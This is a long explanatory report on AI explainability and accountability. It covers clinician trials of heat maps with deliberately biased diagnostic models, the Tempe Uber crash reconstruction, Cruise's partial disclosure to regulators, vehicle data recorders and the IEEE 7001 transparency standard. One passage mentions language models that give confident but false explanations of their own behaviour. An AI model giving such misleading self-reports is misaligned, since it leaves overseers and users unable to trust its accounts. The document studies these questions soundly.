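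Some medical papers now distinguish between a heat map that looks right and one that explains the prediction. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, the regions picked out by experts and Grad-CAM agreed strongly in 74.7% of cases, and experts reported more trust after seeing the maps in 86.7% of evaluations. But the paper describes Grad-CAM as an indicator of plausibility that can't show how the model reached its prediction. The rise in trust is concerning if it comes only from the maps looking right.

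### Clinicians and a model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

A faithful map is useful only if the person who sees it notices when the model is wrong. US regulators had called for software whose reasoning clinicians can review. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians catch a bad model when they can do so, in a randomised experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023.

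In 13 states, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions. The model was a standard one for three of those six and deliberately biased for the other three, for example by giving a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heat maps.

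The researchers meant the biased models' heat maps to be obviously wrong. As the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes, the maps for the age-based model highlighted bones, which show a patient's age, instead of the lungs. The explanation was therefore revealing the fault. Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without a model, and changed as follows:

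| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). A useful benefit is still possible, since 7.2 points would be nearly two thirds of the accuracy lost with the biased models, but on average most of the loss remained. According to The Hospitalist, the loss without explanations came mainly from lower specificity, as clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

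The clinicians' performance fell by 11.3 points with biased predictions alone and by 9.1 points with biased predictions and heat-map explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive. Because the fall was larger without explanations, the experiment doesn't show that heat maps made the clinicians worse. It supports only the weaker claim that heat maps are an unreliable safeguard.

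The participants may have been poorly prepared to use the maps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. They also took part through a web survey, without a real patient or colleagues to consult. In the apartment-price experiments, a specific warning helped people more than seeing the model's weights, so a fair next test would be to repeat the comparison after warning clinicians about the bias.

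### Later trials

Heat maps did much better in a 2026 mammography experiment. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus Grad-CAM maps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the wrong advice came before the radiologists' own reading, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heat maps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When it came afterwards, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one 33.9% of the time without heat maps and 17.2% with them.

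The effect may well be smaller elsewhere. The radiologists always saw the heat maps in the last round, after reading every examination twice. In the study's adjusted analysis, the odds of following wrong early advice fell by 44%, which would lower the rate from 36.1% to only about 24%. The researchers also created the errors by altering the recommendation after the model had produced it, so a map based on the model's original output could have contradicted the false advice, which may have helped the radiologists reject it. In the Michigan experiment, the prediction and the map came from the same biased model.

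Other experiments found that marking the image can make people more willing to agree with the system's advice. *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes one on chest X-rays. It compared local explanations, which point to features of the image at hand, with global ones, which rely on typical examples. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when given local explanations, which is a benefit only when the advice is good.

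In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted half of the AI's false diagnoses, and heat maps led to more false diagnoses than any other format. The most effective format, a box around the suspicious area with a written report, still left 32% of diagnoses false and another 20% partly false. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per format, so the ranking of formats is less certain than physicians' general tendency to accept bad advice.

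Written explanations may serve some clinicians better than heat maps. Spitzer and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from a language model on physicians making radiology diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 7.2% over an answer with no explanation (p = 0.040) and by 9.7% over a list of alternative diagnoses (p = 0.004). A doctor can check the individual claims in a written argument, such as whether the fluid is really there, but a heat map shows only a location. This was also a controlled study of written cases, and the general-audience experiments described earlier found no such gain from explanations written by language models.

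*Fool Me Once?* (2024) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. Explanations helped when they and the advice were both correct or both wrong, and did harm when only one was correct. For instance, a correct description of an X-ray could persuade people to accept the wrong diagnosis that came with it. Reporting only average accuracy can hide this effect, so trials need to vary the correctness of the advice and the explanation separately.

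The overall evidence is still thin. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of imaging models. Methods that highlight parts of the image often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. Under the review's criteria, any study with fewer than ten clinicians has a high risk of bias, which would include the six-reader mammography experiment.

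### False hope, and what to do instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. A heat map shows where something in the image influenced the model, but not what it was. If the hot area covers the lower left lung, the model may have responded to signs of pneumonia, the edge of the heart, or an artefact in the image. Doctors tend to assume it responded to whatever they would have looked for themselves. The three recommended thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals, and warned against making explainability a condition for clinical use. They still considered explanations useful for developing and auditing models.

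*To explain or not to explain?* gives further arguments against relying on explanations. Clinicians may care more about whether a source is trustworthy than about how it reached its answer. For some conditions, experts disagree on the right answer, so it is unclear what a good explanation should contain. Someone can also deliberately manipulate an explanation method to produce misleading output.

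By contrast, *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that physicians need to reconstruct the factors crucial to an output in order to evaluate it. Effective explanations would also help them discuss choices with patients and could affect how they behave when they may be legally liable. But the paper finds all current approaches somewhat unsatisfactory, so it disagrees with Ghassemi and colleagues more about what to aim for than about what heat maps can do now. The defence of approximate explanations mentioned in the pneumonia case goes further, and the mammography experiment supports it for specialists who can check the highlighted tissue themselves.

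For hospitals choosing a system today, the evidence favours Ghassemi and colleagues on the main point, which is that no heat map should count as the safeguard against a faulty model, because clinicians followed a biased model even when its heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the body. Validation could easily have caught that model by comparing its errors in patients over and under 80, but only if someone had thought to divide the results by age. Heat maps could still help here, because a developer who looked through a few hundred and kept seeing bones highlighted would have good reason to make that comparison before any clinician used the model.

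## The Tempe crash: what recorded data could and could not explain

Crash investigators can't rerun a crash the way a hospital can rerun an X-ray to check a doubtful heat map. They have to work from what the vehicle stored and what its maker hands over. In Tempe, Arizona, an unusually full record let investigators work out why an automated car had not braked for a pedestrian. Data also existed for a San Francisco crash five years later, but the company gave regulators an incomplete account of that data.

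### The last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the crash from the system's own data:

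| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Nowhere: a stationary object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between nowhere and along the next lane |
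| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane. The system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Same. An alert sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel |

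The system predicted an object's path from its class and its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it). It assigned a goal based on the class, except for objects classed as "other", which had none. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored this history and treated the object as new.

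If the lidar detects someone 0.6 metres further across the road after 0.4 seconds, that person is walking at 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, they will be another 5.7 metres across in 3.8 seconds, possibly in front of the car. Without the first position, the software can't calculate a speed. In Tempe, it lost the pedestrian's earlier positions several times in under five seconds. When its classification of her briefly stayed the same, it assumed she was travelling along the road like a vehicle. It could have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk.

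Uber had also limited how hard the system could brake. The software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back the brakes for one second, without warning the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it added this delay because false alarms could have caused violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

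At 43.2 mph, a car decelerating at the 7 m/s² limit needs about 27 metres to stop. The logged speeds imply that the pedestrian was about 22 metres away when the system suppressed braking. Police estimated that the car could have braked at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached that level instantly. Brakes take a moment to respond, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

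Volvo's emergency braking was off because Uber had arranged for it to deactivate whenever the automated system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### Findings that needed the internal log

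The log shows that radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour as the crash found visibility considerably better than the forward video suggests. An investigator with only the video and the car's movements could easily have concluded, wrongly, that nobody could have seen her in time, because she appears on the video about two seconds before impact.

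The log also explains why the car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph before the operator touched the wheel. It was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before impact. From the speeds alone, this looks like a weak attempt to avoid the pedestrian.

Without the log, at least three explanations would have fitted the evidence. The sensors might have missed the pedestrian, the software might have predicted her path wrongly, or it might have detected the danger and withheld braking. All three would have produced nearly the same video and speeds, but they call for different repairs. The log showed that the software predicted her path wrongly until 1.2 seconds before impact and then withheld braking. A record of faults alone would not have helped, because the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

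Uber changed both parts of the design. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes newer software that keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes and no longer suppresses braking. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through this software and reported that it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before that moment.

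That rerun suggests another way to recover internal states. If a company keeps the raw sensor data and the exact version of the software, someone with internal access to the software can in principle replay the data and regenerate the classifications, even if the car never logged them. However, small differences in timing may change the result. A log is simpler to use, but it has to be detailed enough to capture rapid changes, since two of the changes in Tempe came only 0.1 seconds after the previous entry.

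### What the log left open

The log shows that the system's classification of the pedestrian kept changing, but not why. Neither NTSB report traces the lidar's switches between "vehicle" and "other" to anything in the classifier or its training. Investigators could still make a useful diagnosis, because keeping an object's tracking history when its class changes makes the system safer even if the classifier still makes mistakes. An engineer would have needed the classifier's weights and training data to fix the classifier itself.

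The driving system's log also couldn't explain the operator's behaviour. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and said she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been attentive. She told investigators she had been attending to a tablet that showed the route and let her flag unusual events. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. Video from inside the car showed her looking down from 6 seconds until 1 second before impact, and phone records showed she was streaming a television programme.

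Investigators needed interviews and company records to explain why Uber had relied so heavily on one distracted operator. Uber had recently stopped using a second operator in each car, and it rarely checked the cabin videos to see whether operators were paying attention. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally encountering pedestrians crossing mid-block. Uber trained operators for this, but its software had no provision for it. The NTSB counted the company's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing causes.

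Most of the evidence about the software came from Uber. The company gave the NTSB a summary of the relevant events and, on request, a playback of the sensor data. Its chief of staff was also one of the three members of the technical investigation group, with an NTSB investigator and a director from Volvo. Investigators found that Uber's figures for the car's motion matched those in Volvo's own modules. But the Volvo modules stored nothing about object classes or suppressed braking, so investigators had no separate record to check the most important findings against. The investigation therefore depended on Uber's cooperation, although there is no sign that Uber altered anything, and the data were damaging to the company.

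### When the company tells regulators only part of the story

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped with her trapped underneath. According to a company statement carried by TipRanks, it then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her, because it had classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one. As in Tempe, video showed the car's movement but not the internal classification that caused it.

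Cruise staff met regulators the next day and, by the company's account, played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that connection problems had sometimes stopped the video (Fortune, 2024). Nobody from Cruise said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, because they wanted the video to "speak for itself". The company also gave the media an incomplete video.

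California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the video up to the first stop. It learned of the second movement from another government agency, then asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. According to InsideEVs, the state's utilities commission, which also licenses driverless taxis, alleged that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging and given it no video. Cruise's early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, left out the dragging, though the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that its later 30-day report included it.

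Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators in the meetings, but it criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure. Smith points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. Press coverage is a poor substitute for the report. Luu read five news stories about it and suspected that four were written by people who hadn't read the report.

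According to Self Drive News, the motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the company's failure to disclose details of the crash. Cruise offered the utilities commission a settlement on 5 January 2024 (Cruise, 2024) and eventually paid it $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September for the incomplete reports. In November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. These payments total about $2.1 million, but losing the permits probably hurt the company more. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

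Regulators needed a way to get the full record promptly without relying on the company to point out what mattered. Recording more data in the car would not have solved this problem.

### What cars have to record and report

Most modern cars have an event data recorder, usually in the module that controls the airbags. It saves a few seconds of speed, braking, seat-belt use and similar data when the airbags deploy or the speed changes sharply. US rules don't require carmakers to install one, but they specify what it must store if they do. In 2024 NHTSA extended the required pre-crash data from 5 seconds to 20. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) covers the same kind of recorder and excludes location, information about the driver, and the date and time from the recorded data.

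Such a recorder may not trigger when a car hits a pedestrian. The Volvo's threshold for a sudden deceleration was a loss of 7 mph within a second. If the car weighed about 2,300 kg, and the woman and her bicycle about 85 kg, the impact itself would have slowed the car by only about 1.4 mph. The airbags didn't deploy, but the restraint system tightened the driver's seat belt 1.7 seconds after impact, when further contact with the pedestrian made the car move as if it were running off the road.

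Automated cars also need a record of the driving system. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from SAE International, notes that the system could be the only witness to a collision. The UN calls such a recorder a data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD. The first version, in the UN's rules for automated lane keeping, logs events such as switching the system on or off and asking the driver to take over, which helps settle whether the person or the system was driving. In Tempe it would have shown that the system was in control, which nobody disputed.

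The newer UN rules cover automated driving systems in general and call for more recorded data. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* describes time-stamped events, such as leaving the operating domain, plus continuous data on the car's motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. According to a UNECE amendment proposal, the working group also agreed to require camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. That window would have included the first detection in Tempe, but the images alone would have been misleading in the same way as the video. The group's approval of definitions for detected objects, recorded in UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), is therefore more important than the image requirement. The same notes list fire-resistant storage as unresolved.

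The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the new rules in June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that they also require audited safety management and continuous monitoring after a car goes on sale. The rules are not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the rules fail only if more than a fifth of those countries do, so they could take effect at the end of January 2027.

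The United States belongs to a separate agreement with a parallel set of rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in that agreement decides through its own process how much of a rule to adopt, and may report that it can't adopt the rule.

Under an NHTSA order first issued in 2021, US companies must already report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. A 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. In 2026 NHTSA asked for a three-year renewal of its authority to collect the reports, streamlined to focus on safety-critical information. The company writes the report, so the requirement doesn't remove the weakness that the Cruise case exposed.

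The UN rules may improve access to stored data. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, so an investigator wouldn't need the manufacturer's tools.

CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, wants limits on how much data cars must store, warning in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive retention would needlessly inflate storage costs. This is a reasonable objection to keeping all the raw video and lidar data, but a weak one to logging internal states. If a car tracks 100 objects, updates each ten times a second and uses 100 bytes per update, it produces 100 kilobytes a second. Fourteen seconds would take up 1.4 megabytes, less than many phone photographs.

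Deciding which internal states belong on a standard list is harder. SAE's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* recommends 39 data elements to show what the system "saw" and "did". The faults in Tempe were in the steps between, where the software turned detections into predictions and predictions into braking. Suppressed braking was a feature of Uber's design, so a general list might well omit it. A rule could instead require each manufacturer to log every state in which its software cancels or delays a safety action, and to publish what each entry means.

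### The ethical black box

A year before the Tempe crash, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots and other autonomous systems, modeled on the flight recorders that airliners have to carry. It would continuously record a system's sensor data and the relevant parts of its internal status. Winfield and Jirotka argued that investigators would need this record to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that nobody could properly assign responsibility without it. They also thought the public was unlikely to trust robots without such a recorder.

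They and their colleagues then developed a way to test the idea on staged accidents. Volunteers play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators, who work from the recorder's data and interviews. In one scenario, an older woman lives at home with a robot that should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her collapsed and the robot wandering aimlessly, having called nobody. The robot might have failed to detect the fall, mistaken it for a rest, or tried to call and lost its connection. A witness who arrives later can't tell which of these happened, but investigators might be able to from a record of the robot's internal states.

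A staged accident is useful for testing a recorder because, as in a planted-flaw test, the organisers can know the true cause. It also has the same weakness, since people who design both the recorder and the accident may unintentionally choose causes that the recorder captures well. The test is more convincing if one team builds the recorder and another chooses the fault.

### A reconstruction test for any recorder

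A recorder is good enough for accident investigation if an independent party can reconstruct the event and its cause from the record alone. The two crashes and the staged accidents suggest a way to test this before a system goes into service:

1. Choose several faults that would look alike from outside, such as a missed detection, a wrong path prediction and suppressed braking. Stage a crash for each with a dummy on a test track, or in simulation with the real recording software.
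2. Have the investigators retrieve the data themselves, using only the public interface and the published description of the format. They may not ask the manufacturer for help. If they can't get the data, the recorder fails.
3. Ask for a timeline and a cause, and score them separately. A record may give every speed correctly and still leave the cause open.
4. Tamper with some of the records, for instance by cutting one off early, and see whether the investigators notice. A clip that ends when the car first stops would be a fair imitation of what California's regulators said they saw.
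5. Repeat the analysis with parts of the record removed. If the investigators do just as well without the video, the manufacturer may not need to keep so much of it.

The test has to include enough staged crashes that an investigator is unlikely to pass by guessing. With four equally plausible causes, an investigator who guesses will be right a quarter of the time, but will be right about five crashes in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts (0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001).

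Uber's recorded data would be good enough to reconstruct the timeline of the crash. It would probably not be enough on its own to explain the cause, because investigators relied on the company to explain what action suppression was and why the software had dropped the tracking history. A published description of those features, filed with the certifier before testing began, could have provided that explanation. It might also have led the certifier to ask, before the crash, what the car would do if the operator wasn't looking.

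## IEEE 7001: specifying and grading transparency for each recipient

Investigators in Tempe learned from Uber's logs, which the company handed over, that the software had suppressed braking. A certifier or buyer who doesn't want to rely on a company happening to log and share the right data has to state in advance what a system must record or explain, and to whom. IEEE 7001-2021, a technical standard from the engineering association IEEE, provides a way to write these requirements and grade a finished system against them.

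IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active, approved on 8 December 2021 and published on 4 March 2022. It covers all autonomous systems, from self-driving vehicles to chatbots, including safety-critical systems and those that use machine learning. Its stated purpose is to provide "measurable, testable levels of transparency", and IEEE adds that it should "always be possible to understand why and how the system behaved" as it did.

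### Five recipients, each with a separate scale

Alan Winfield, one of the two researchers who proposed the ethical black box, chaired the group that wrote the standard. Winfield, Booth and colleagues described the draft in *IEEE P7001* in July 2021. IEEE approved the final text five months later, so the wording of individual levels may have changed since the draft.

The draft grades a system's transparency separately for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale starts at 0, for no transparency, and allows up to five levels above that. Level 1 describes what a well-designed system of 2021 would already have or could easily add. Each higher level is harder to meet, and some require techniques that researchers were still developing.

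For users of a robot, level 1 is a manual explaining how it will behave in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive version. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if...?" Level 5 is undefined. Bystanders need to know first that they are dealing with a machine, then what data it collects about them. The levels for lawyers concern the company, such as whether it has certified quality management and has carried out an ethical risk assessment.

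A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A braking controller with a good manual and no log would therefore comply. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading, and they want assessors to report a grade for each group.

### Where the levels reach the internals

The investigators' levels are cumulative. For robots, Winfield and colleagues summarise them as follows:

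| Level | Requirement | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback | An outside view |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | Inputs and outputs |
| 3 | The log also follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | The first internal states |
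| 4 | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions | More internal states |
| 5 | The designers also give investigators tools for visualising the log | No new data, but easier reading |

Level 3 is the first level that records what happens inside the system. Level 4 is harder to build because the logger needs access to control processes that a robot's programming interface doesn't normally expose.

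In Tempe, the forward video would have met level 1, even though it was misleading. A level 2 log would have shown the detections and the lack of braking. Investigators needed the decisions in level 3 to learn that the software had suppressed braking, and the reasons in level 4 to learn what path it had predicted for the pedestrian. But the summary of level 4 doesn't specify how far back a reason has to go. "Predicted to stay in the next lane" is a reason for not braking, but so is whatever caused the classification to keep changing, which Uber's log didn't contain.

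Level 3 also combines two unrelated requirements, so a log that records every decision and its reasons in the manufacturer's own format gets only level 2, the same grade as a log that records no decisions.

Winfield and colleagues describe the certifiers' levels in less detail, partly through examples:

| Level | What the certifier receives | Type of access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents showing how the designer verified and validated the system, including at least a technical specification | Development records |
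| 2 | In the examples, certification against a product safety standard, plus descriptions of the system and its validation | Development records |
| 3 | In one example, a high-level model (simulation) of the system as well | Queries to a stand-in |
| Higher levels, in general terms | Possibly source code and everything needed to repeat the verification and validation. For learning systems, the make-up and origin of the training data | Internals and fuller records |

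Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its purpose. The level 3 simulation has the same weakness as a surrogate model, because what a certifier learns by querying it may not be true of the real robot. Someone still has to run the same situations on the robot and compare the results.

The higher levels mention source code but not weights. A neural network's weights determine what it detects, while its source code may reveal little more than how its layers are arranged. A certifier of the braking controller should therefore explicitly specify access to the trained network, rather than assuming it is included in the materials needed to repeat the tests.

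### A vacuum cleaner for hospitals

The standard has two procedures. A System Transparency Specification sets the level that a system must reach for each group, before or during its design. A System Transparency Assessment records the levels that an existing system reaches and the evidence for each. Comparing the two shows where the system falls short of its specification. Neither procedure determines how much transparency is enough. Winfield and colleagues recommend basing that decision on an ethical risk assessment, and expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels.

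They illustrate the specification with nextVac, a fictional company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell a new model to hospitals, clinics and care homes. The company visits these kinds of places, writes the transparency specification, drafts a product design, assesses its ethical risks, and repeats the process until the design is feasible and meets the needs it found.

The example stops at the specification. Suppose nextVac then builds a prototype and assesses it. The first two columns below come from Winfield and colleagues, and the last two describe the imaginary prototype:

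| Recipient | Required | Prototype | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual and an interactive visual guide | Both are ready | 1 and 2 |
| Public | 2: lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, visible cues to where its sensors are, and public information on the data it stores | The lights and sounds work, but nextVac has published nothing about data | 1 |
| Certifiers | 3: safety certification, descriptions of the system and its validation, and a simulation | No simulation yet | 2 |
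| Investigators | 3: a standard-format log that includes high-level decisions | The log includes decisions, but in nextVac's own format | 2 |
| Lawyers | 4: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and complete audit trails for all three | All in place | 4 |

The company can close two of the three gaps itself, by publishing the missing information and building the simulation. The gap in the log is harder to close. Winfield and colleagues note that no logging standard yet existed for robots in general, so in 2021 nextVac might have had no way to reach the level their example requires. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) has since offered a draft standard for social robots, but the field for recording a decision and its reason is optional.

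The specification also has to justify the levels it leaves out. The nextVac specification doesn't require a "why did you just do that?" function, because the robot has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. It doesn't require a log of reasons, because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. A certifier can challenge these arguments before the robot is built. If nextVac later added a navigation system that learned, one of the two reasons for omitting the log would no longer hold.

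An assessment is harder to use without a specification. Winfield and colleagues also assess RoboTED, a fictional internet-connected teddy bear with a chatbot. It reaches level 2 for investigators, assuming its designers add the data recorder that an earlier risk assessment recommended. If the bear said something that frightened a child, the log should show what it heard and said, but not necessarily how the chatbot produced those words. The example doesn't include a required level, so readers can't tell whether level 2 is good enough.

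### What a passed level proves

The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to the recipient. These conditions are close to the three tests that any mechanism needs. The test for each level is much simpler. The assessor only determines whether the required property is "demonstrably present", so a system can pass without evidence that anyone has learned anything from the feature.

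In principle, a "why did you just do that?" function that gave false answers would not comply, because only honest information counts. But an assessor who only confirms that the robot answers the question cannot tell whether the answer is honest. The heat-map methods that produced almost the same picture for an untrained network as for a trained one would also have passed a check that an explanation was present.

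This weakness matters more now than when the group wrote the draft. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered such a function beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now write a fluent answer for almost any robot, so having the function is weaker evidence that the robot's makers have solved the underlying problem. A robot built on one of the *Pando* models that gave confident but false explanations would still answer every "why" question.

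Checking for presence is still reasonable, partly because two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a log exists than on how well a person understands it. Security auditors often do the same, for instance when they confirm that a hospital encrypts its patient data. A missing feature can also be decisive, since an investigator can't learn anything from a log that doesn't exist. Winfield and colleagues argue that low grades are especially useful for systems that learn, because they reveal gaps that a manufacturer might prefer not to disclose.

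The group sometimes couldn't foresee what a recipient would want the information for, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure it. Members disagreed about whether a plain log was enough or whether the system should also interpret it, since an interpretation can introduce errors. They also recognised that explanations can make people overconfident, but checking only that an explanation is present can't show whether this has happened.

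Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed criticism in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update*. Writing for the European Commission's research service, they reviewed an October 2021 draft and found that words such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" needed tighter definitions before assessors could apply them uniformly. They also doubted that anyone could systematically assess the highest levels, such as those requiring natural-language explanations.

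Their scores for how well the draft covered the EU's proposed AI Act support the same conclusion. With 1 meaning complete coverage in ideal detail, the draft scored 0.75 for record-keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency towards users. A draft standard on bias scored slightly higher for transparency towards users, at 0.25. IEEE 7001's score there was low partly because the proposed law required specific contents in the instructions for use, while the standard deals mostly with explaining behaviour. But the scores also suggest that the standard is most useful where the mechanism is a log, which is where checking for presence works best. European standards bodies have since drafted their own logging standard, and its public enquiry ran until 20 August 2026, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

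Vague wording also appears in documents other than IEEE 7001. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared seven of them, including the AI Act and the related standard IEEE 7000. It found that the definitions and requirements were often vague, and that the documents differed considerably on what information to provide and to whom.

### The standard in a hardware store

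In *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) studied people's emotions around robots by having 146 people shop in a mock hardware store with help from a humanlike robot. For one group, the researchers used IEEE 7001 to design transparency features for users and bystanders. They put up explanatory signs, and the robot volunteered product details, named its sources, explained how the store would use personal data, and announced that it was about to open its hand before passing over a bottle.

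All 21 people in this group opened a customer account, which meant giving the robot their name and email address, compared with 17 of 22 (77%) in the neutral group. This is weak evidence that the features made people more willing to share data, because 21 of 22 people in a third group also opened an account, and their robot behaved exactly like the neutral one until it dropped the bottle, after the account scene. Across the two comparison groups, 38 of 44 people opened an account, and the difference from 21 of 21 could easily be chance (p = 0.17 by Fisher's exact test).

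Even a clear difference would not have shown that people understood more. The choice of drill might have provided some evidence, but everyone in all three groups chose the better one, so the extra information could not have improved the choice.

The robot also had no decisions to explain, because a hidden operator chose its lines from a prepared script. This method is common in robotics research and suited the experiment. But it means the researchers could build features from the standard, and people could respond to them, with no automated decision process behind the explanations.

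Winfield and colleagues hoped that people would apply the standard to real systems and write more precise versions for fields such as autonomous vehicles and healthcare. IEEE's page for the standard lists no active projects by the group that wrote it. Until someone writes such versions, each certifier has to decide what "appropriate" means for a car or a ventilator.

### Related documents from NIST and ISO

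Three other documents cover similar ground, but none of them can replace the missing tests.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its four principles of explainable AI as a final report in September 2021. Compliance is voluntary. Under the principles, a system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs
- make them understandable to the people they are for
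- make sure that they correctly reflect how it produced the output
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output

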